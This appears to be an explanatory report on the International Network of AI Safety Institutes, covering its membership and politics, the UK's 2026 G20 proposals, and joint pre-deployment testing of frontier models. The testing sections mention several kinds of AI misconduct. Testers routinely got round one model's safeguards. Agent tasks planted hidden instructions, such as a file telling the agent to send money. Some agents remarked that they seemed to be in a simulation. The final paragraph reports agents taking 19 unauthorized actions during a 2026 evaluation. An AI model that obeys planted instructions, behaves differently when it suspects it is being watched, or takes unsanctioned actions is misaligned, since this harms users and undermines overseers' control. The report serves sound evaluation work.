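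The other reading is that the members gave up the word "safety", and some of their agenda, to keep the United States in the group. Most frontier developers are American, so the network would have lost much of its value without the American testers. The Trump administration likes measurement, and the US–UK technology deal of September 2025 had already used that language for the two institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* takes the change more or less at face value, as a longer-term commitment to rigorous and comparable methods.

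The second reading seems more accurate, though the evidence is circumstantial because the official announcement attributes nothing to American pressure. All ten founding members, including the United States, were still listed in July 2026, and the Network's guidance that month built on an American document. In 2024, CSIS had identified another reason for Washington to stay: the EU's AI Office was writing rules that would mostly affect American companies, and the Network gave American officials a forum with that office. But the retreat was also real, and members that avoid discussing risk in order to stay together will find it harder to warn anyone about it.

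The coordinator seems to have less authority than the word "chair" suggests. Britain organises the discussions and leads the drafting. The institute promised that in 2026 it would turn the points members agreed on into detailed guidance and hold another meeting at the India AI Impact Summit in February. At that meeting, members would compare lessons, try their methods on real uses of AI and set priorities. The institute's account of the Network's work five months later doesn't report any decisions from the meeting, and its outcome is unclear.

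Members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the Network's first best-practice document, written for outside organisations that test AI. Three members had also published papers on questions left open in San Diego. Canada's institute argued that testers should disclose as much as possible but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. France's institute advised testers with few resources to start from the decision their results would inform. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of the model alone. The members plan to write about agents next.

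The Network produced its first common guidance about 20 months after its founding. That was quick for ten governments, but several generations of AI models came out in the meantime.

### Who belongs

China's absence from the network has drawn the most comment. China had attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and a Chinese company had signed the Seoul commitments. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence", and Time made the same point from San Francisco. On the day Raimondo addressed the meeting, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a reasoning model that observers thought was the first to rival OpenAI's o1. The network was set up to understand frontier AI, and it will miss a good deal by excluding one of the two countries that build most of it.

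The American reply was political. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told the meeting in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road". There is also a practical case for leaving China out. The Seoul statement encouraged members to protect sensitive research, and they would probably share less about dangerous capabilities if a rival belonged to the Network. This argument is strong for unpublished test results but much weaker for general guidance on evaluation, which the Network publishes and people in China can read.

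The choice of the other members is also a little odd. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement, and CSIS describes them as potential members at that stage, but in September 2024 the US government confirmed Kenya as the tenth member instead. A possible reason is the mission statement's emphasis on cultural and linguistic diversity and on sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries. Kenya was the only African member. India isn't a member either, though it hosted a summit at which the Network was due to meet.

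### The offer of November 2026

Britain next plans to work through its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include China, India, Germany, Italy and the United States. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September 2026 that he wanted common principles and standards that would provide the transparency and access countries need, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026).

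Burnham went further on 30 November, before the House of Commons Liaison Committee. He quoted a letter that AISI had sent him, which warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute added that it was highly uncertain about this. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives the transcript. Burnham proposed four principles:

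- People should control AI at every level, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. Burnham suggested they might work inside the companies.
- AI should serve good purposes such as science and medicine, and developers should keep it from people who would misuse it.

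Burnham hopes the G20 will turn these into a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also contains two promises that involve AISI directly. Burnham said he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries to help make frontier models safe, and that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

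The offer of help could be valuable to governments that have no testers of their own, but the announcement gives no terms. It doesn't specify which countries would qualify, whether they would see results from unreleased models, or how AISI would divide its staff between them and its work at home. The government has committed another £500 million to AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but hasn't said how much of it is for AISI. The announcement also doesn't mention the Network, although Britain coordinates it and it works mainly on evaluation standards.

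The G20 may be harder to persuade. Stan reported in September, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026), that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Burnham's plan doesn't openly conflict with that position, because he has proposed standards and principles and could leave the checking to existing institutes. He also took care to call his principles "guardrails", which he described as President Trump's phrase. Chatham House argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the plan needs both the United States and China. Enikos, relaying Politico in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable.

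The result matters a great deal because Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). As of 5 December, there was no sign that AISI had published the promised standards. Even if it publishes them before Miami, the other governments will have only days to study them.

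## The joint tests and what they found

In late 2024, AISI and the US institute jointly tested two models before their release. The Network's members then ran three joint testing exercises, mainly to compare methods.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the two institutes published their findings four weeks later. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The testing was joint in that the institutes discussed methods and interpretation together, but each ran its own tests, and they set the model different tasks in hacking and software.

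The US institute mostly used public material. It asked the model multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory biology, gave it the 40 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark, and set it nine tasks that required an agent to improve a machine-learning model. AISI used 47 hacking challenges. Outside and in-house experts had written 32 of these privately, so those were less likely to be in the model's training data. AISI also set 14 tasks in software, AI development and general reasoning. AISI did not release its biology findings.

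For comparison, the institutes also ran the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and on some tests OpenAI's o1-preview. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1 in the same way, but added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison and did not cover safeguards. The table shows the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
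| Cybench hacking challenges | US institute | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | AISI | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking, apprentice level | AISI | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US institute | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

An "apprentice" here has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. On the machine-learning tasks, a score of 0% matches the unimproved model and 100% matches the best human result. The apprentice score for o1 is uncertain because the report gives 46% in its summary and 36% in its results. There were 13 tasks at that level, and no whole number of them comes to 36%, so 46% is probably right.

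Neither model was clearly a big advance on what people could already use. In biology, Sonnet did worse than human experts on most of the question sets, but slightly better on DNA and protein sequences once it had software tools. o1 came close to the experts on those sequences. When the US institute turned some of the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, scores generally fell, so the answer options had probably been helping the models. AISI's staff also gave Sonnet hints on three hacking tasks it had failed, to see how much human help it needed, but it still finished none of them.

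US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that testers could routinely get round the version of the safeguards they were given, as earlier research had found with other models.

The institutes called all of these findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a verdict on whether a model was safe to release. They had little time, and they had tuned their agent software mainly to the Claude models in the first test, which may have held the OpenAI models back. The o1 they received was an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff wrote workarounds, but AISI said it still could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. AISI's tasks were also mostly easy, with few above apprentice level on a difficulty scale that runs up to the skills of a well-resourced state.

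These scores are now out of date. The best models of 2024 failed more than half of AISI's apprentice tasks, while in September 2026 AISI was testing an OpenAI model that the company rated "critical" for cybersecurity. The institutes wrote in 2024 that they planned further joint exercises, but it is unclear whether they have published another joint report on an unreleased model.

### How much a score can bear

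The three hacking rows in the table count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This scoring rule can affect the reported score more than the choice of model does. If a model solves a task in 30% of single attempts, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so it solves the task at least once about 97% of the time. One institute could report 30% and another 97%, and both would be correct. The 97% figure is more useful for assessing an attacker who can retry in private, while the 30% figure is more useful for one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

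o1 solved 34.5% of Cybench's 40 tasks per attempt on average, and 45% with ten attempts at each. More attempts didn't raise the score further because o1's chance of success differed between tasks. It solved some every time and never solved 22. If it had had the same 34.5% chance on every task, it would have solved nearly all of them within ten attempts.

Small test sets are the other difficulty. o1 scored 45% by solving 18 of 40 tasks. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40), or about 8 percentage points, and doubling it gives a 95% margin of roughly 15 points either way. A different set of 40 similar challenges might have produced anything from 30% to 60%. The two best comparison models each solved 14 tasks, or 35%, which is inside that range.

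The models all faced the same tasks, so it is fairer to compare them task by task. o1 solved every task that any other model solved, plus three that no other model did. It was ahead of either runner-up on four tasks and behind on none. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about one time in eight. o1 was probably better at hacking on this benchmark, but 40 tasks are too few to be sure.

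Even a single institute may get different results when it repeats a test. The US institute scored the upgraded Sonnet at 32.5% on Cybench in November and 35% in December, a difference of one task. On the machine-learning tasks, Sonnet's score fell from 57% to 49% at most. Between the two tests, the institute had raised the cap on messages from 60 to 100, limited the running time of the agent's tools to two hours, and doubled the attempts from five to ten. With only nine of these tasks, chance could also explain the drop.

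### The pilot of November 2024

In the Network's first joint exercise, AISI and its American and Singaporean counterparts each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and got different scores, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They used public benchmarks that the best models had already nearly mastered, because they wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same result.

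| Institute | School mathematics (exact answers) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |

The F1 score rewards a model for giving more of the right answer and for adding less to it. In mathematics, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their scores differed, so they exchanged code and logs to find out why. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Fixing these differences made Singapore's score consistent with the other two.

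The gap in reading comprehension scores came from deliberate choices about prompting, not mistakes. The US institute wrote detailed instructions, spent time improving them, and asked the model to reason before answering. The other two institutes gave basic instructions. The US score is therefore closer to the best the model can do, which is what a government worried about a determined attacker should want to know. A hospital buying software might prefer AISI's score, which is closer to what a casual user would get.

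The US institute ran a third benchmark on its own, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute supplied all its worked examples in English, which may explain some of the gap.

### Ten languages

The next exercise, which Singapore led in early 2025, examined languages more thoroughly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The exercise tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts, though some languages had only part of the set.

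A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and then people fluent in the language did the same. The human grade stood when the two disagreed. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but never by more than about 10 to 15 points. On privacy, though, they did worse in English than in other languages.

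The grading model was less reliable than those averages might suggest. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, the grading model had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. An institute that relied only on automatic grading would probably have reported that the models were safer than the human graders found them to be.

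Translation caused a different kind of problem. The Canadian team translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about intellectual property concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested what it was meant to. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture. That would make each test more realistic, but scores in different languages would be harder to compare because the prompts would differ.

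The results also come from a single run per language, and most languages had few graders to check one another's work.

### Agents

All of the Network's ten members except the United States took part in the third exercise, published in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on hacking.

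Singapore led the first strand, which tested two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open one, as agents using simulated tools. Each model was given 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi added to the earlier list and Cantonese and Malay removed. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger, or a password among the messages the agent had to post. Two other models and human graders then judged everything the agent had done, including its reasoning and tool calls.

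The larger model passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 85% and 74% of the previous exercise, because the models, the tasks and the definition of a pass had all changed. An agent now failed an innocent task if it refused it or, in some cases, if it couldn't work the tools. In English, agents couldn't work the tools in about 30% of innocent tasks. A low score can therefore reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour.

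A model could also score higher because it was less capable. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models were just worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

Automatic grading was worse than before. One grading model's grades differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The output of a few agents also included remarks about seeming to be in a simulation, which weakens any conclusion about how they would behave outside one.

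AISI led the hacking strand and ran it with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) records the AI Office's part. The partners tested two open models on Cybench and on 79 easier challenges from the Intercode benchmark. Software checked whether the agent had found the flag. Each model had ten attempts per task, and the testers changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score.

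The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. With the standard prompt, the two models solved about 10% and 8% of Cybench, compared with 68% and 57% of Intercode. Rewording the prompt made no significant difference. Removing a tool didn't either, because the agents usually found another way to run the same commands. Raising the cap on the text an agent could read and write from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) improved the success rate almost not at all, since the model that kept reaching the cap was mostly repeating itself. AISI found in 2026 that higher caps let agents solve harder tasks. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because more capable models might make better use of a higher cap, as Seah and colleagues had warned.

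The testers also found faults in the tests. One Intercode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed for that reason. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The scores may therefore be too low, although some of those tasks were still solvable.

The write-up's closing summary reports that Model F lost accuracy as testers raised the "temperature", the setting that makes a model's output more random. But the detailed analysis attributes this to Model E, whose average score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest settings. The detailed analysis is almost certainly correct.

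### Who ran the models

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for later exercises by the Network and found none. They also found that the institutes that led each of the first three exercises ran the models, while there is no record of Kenya or Canada running models in any of them. Kenya's staff wrote ten of the fraud tasks in the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not give an institute the means to carry one out, though they can't tell whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

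When one institute runs every test, the settings stay the same, which a comparison between languages requires. But when Singapore ran the main language tests for everyone, the other institutes had less chance to catch a mistake in its software. The differences in the pilot's mathematics scores came to light only because three teams had run the same model separately. Repeating part of the tests, as Australia and Japan did in the second exercise, is probably the easiest remedy.

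The American absence from the third exercise was not a complete break, either. The hacking strand used CAISI's version of Cybench.

### What the members agreed

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published eight points on which the Network's members agreed. Several of them answer problems from the exercises:

- Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before they build it, and say so in the report.
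- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, then set prompts and other settings to match. This was the unspoken difference in the pilot's reading test.
- They should publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work, and describe each evaluation separately.
- They should check quality even when money is short, for instance by reading transcripts. That is how a tester finds a misnamed file.
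- They should give uncertainty estimates and make test conditions realistic.

The members also wanted headline findings that non-specialists can follow, and tests that take account of different languages and cultures. Few researchers would dispute any of this, but a written commitment from ten governments' testers is still useful because it lets a developer ask why a particular test falls short.

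They left open whether an evaluation needs a risk model and how flexible a report template should be. They also left open the three questions that the Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes later took up in their papers.

The July 2026 guidance gives more practical detail. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, it covers choosing benchmarks, keeping model settings and scoring comparable, improving prompts and tools in rounds until the test measures what it should, and keeping logs that help testers find bugs. These are mostly decisions for testers to make and record, so two institutes that follow the guidance could still choose different numbers of attempts and publish different scores, but a reader should be able to see why.

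Agents, the next subject of the guidance, also pose the greatest practical risks in testing. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in August 2026, after an evaluation in late July. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in that evaluation, across 10 of 122 runs.
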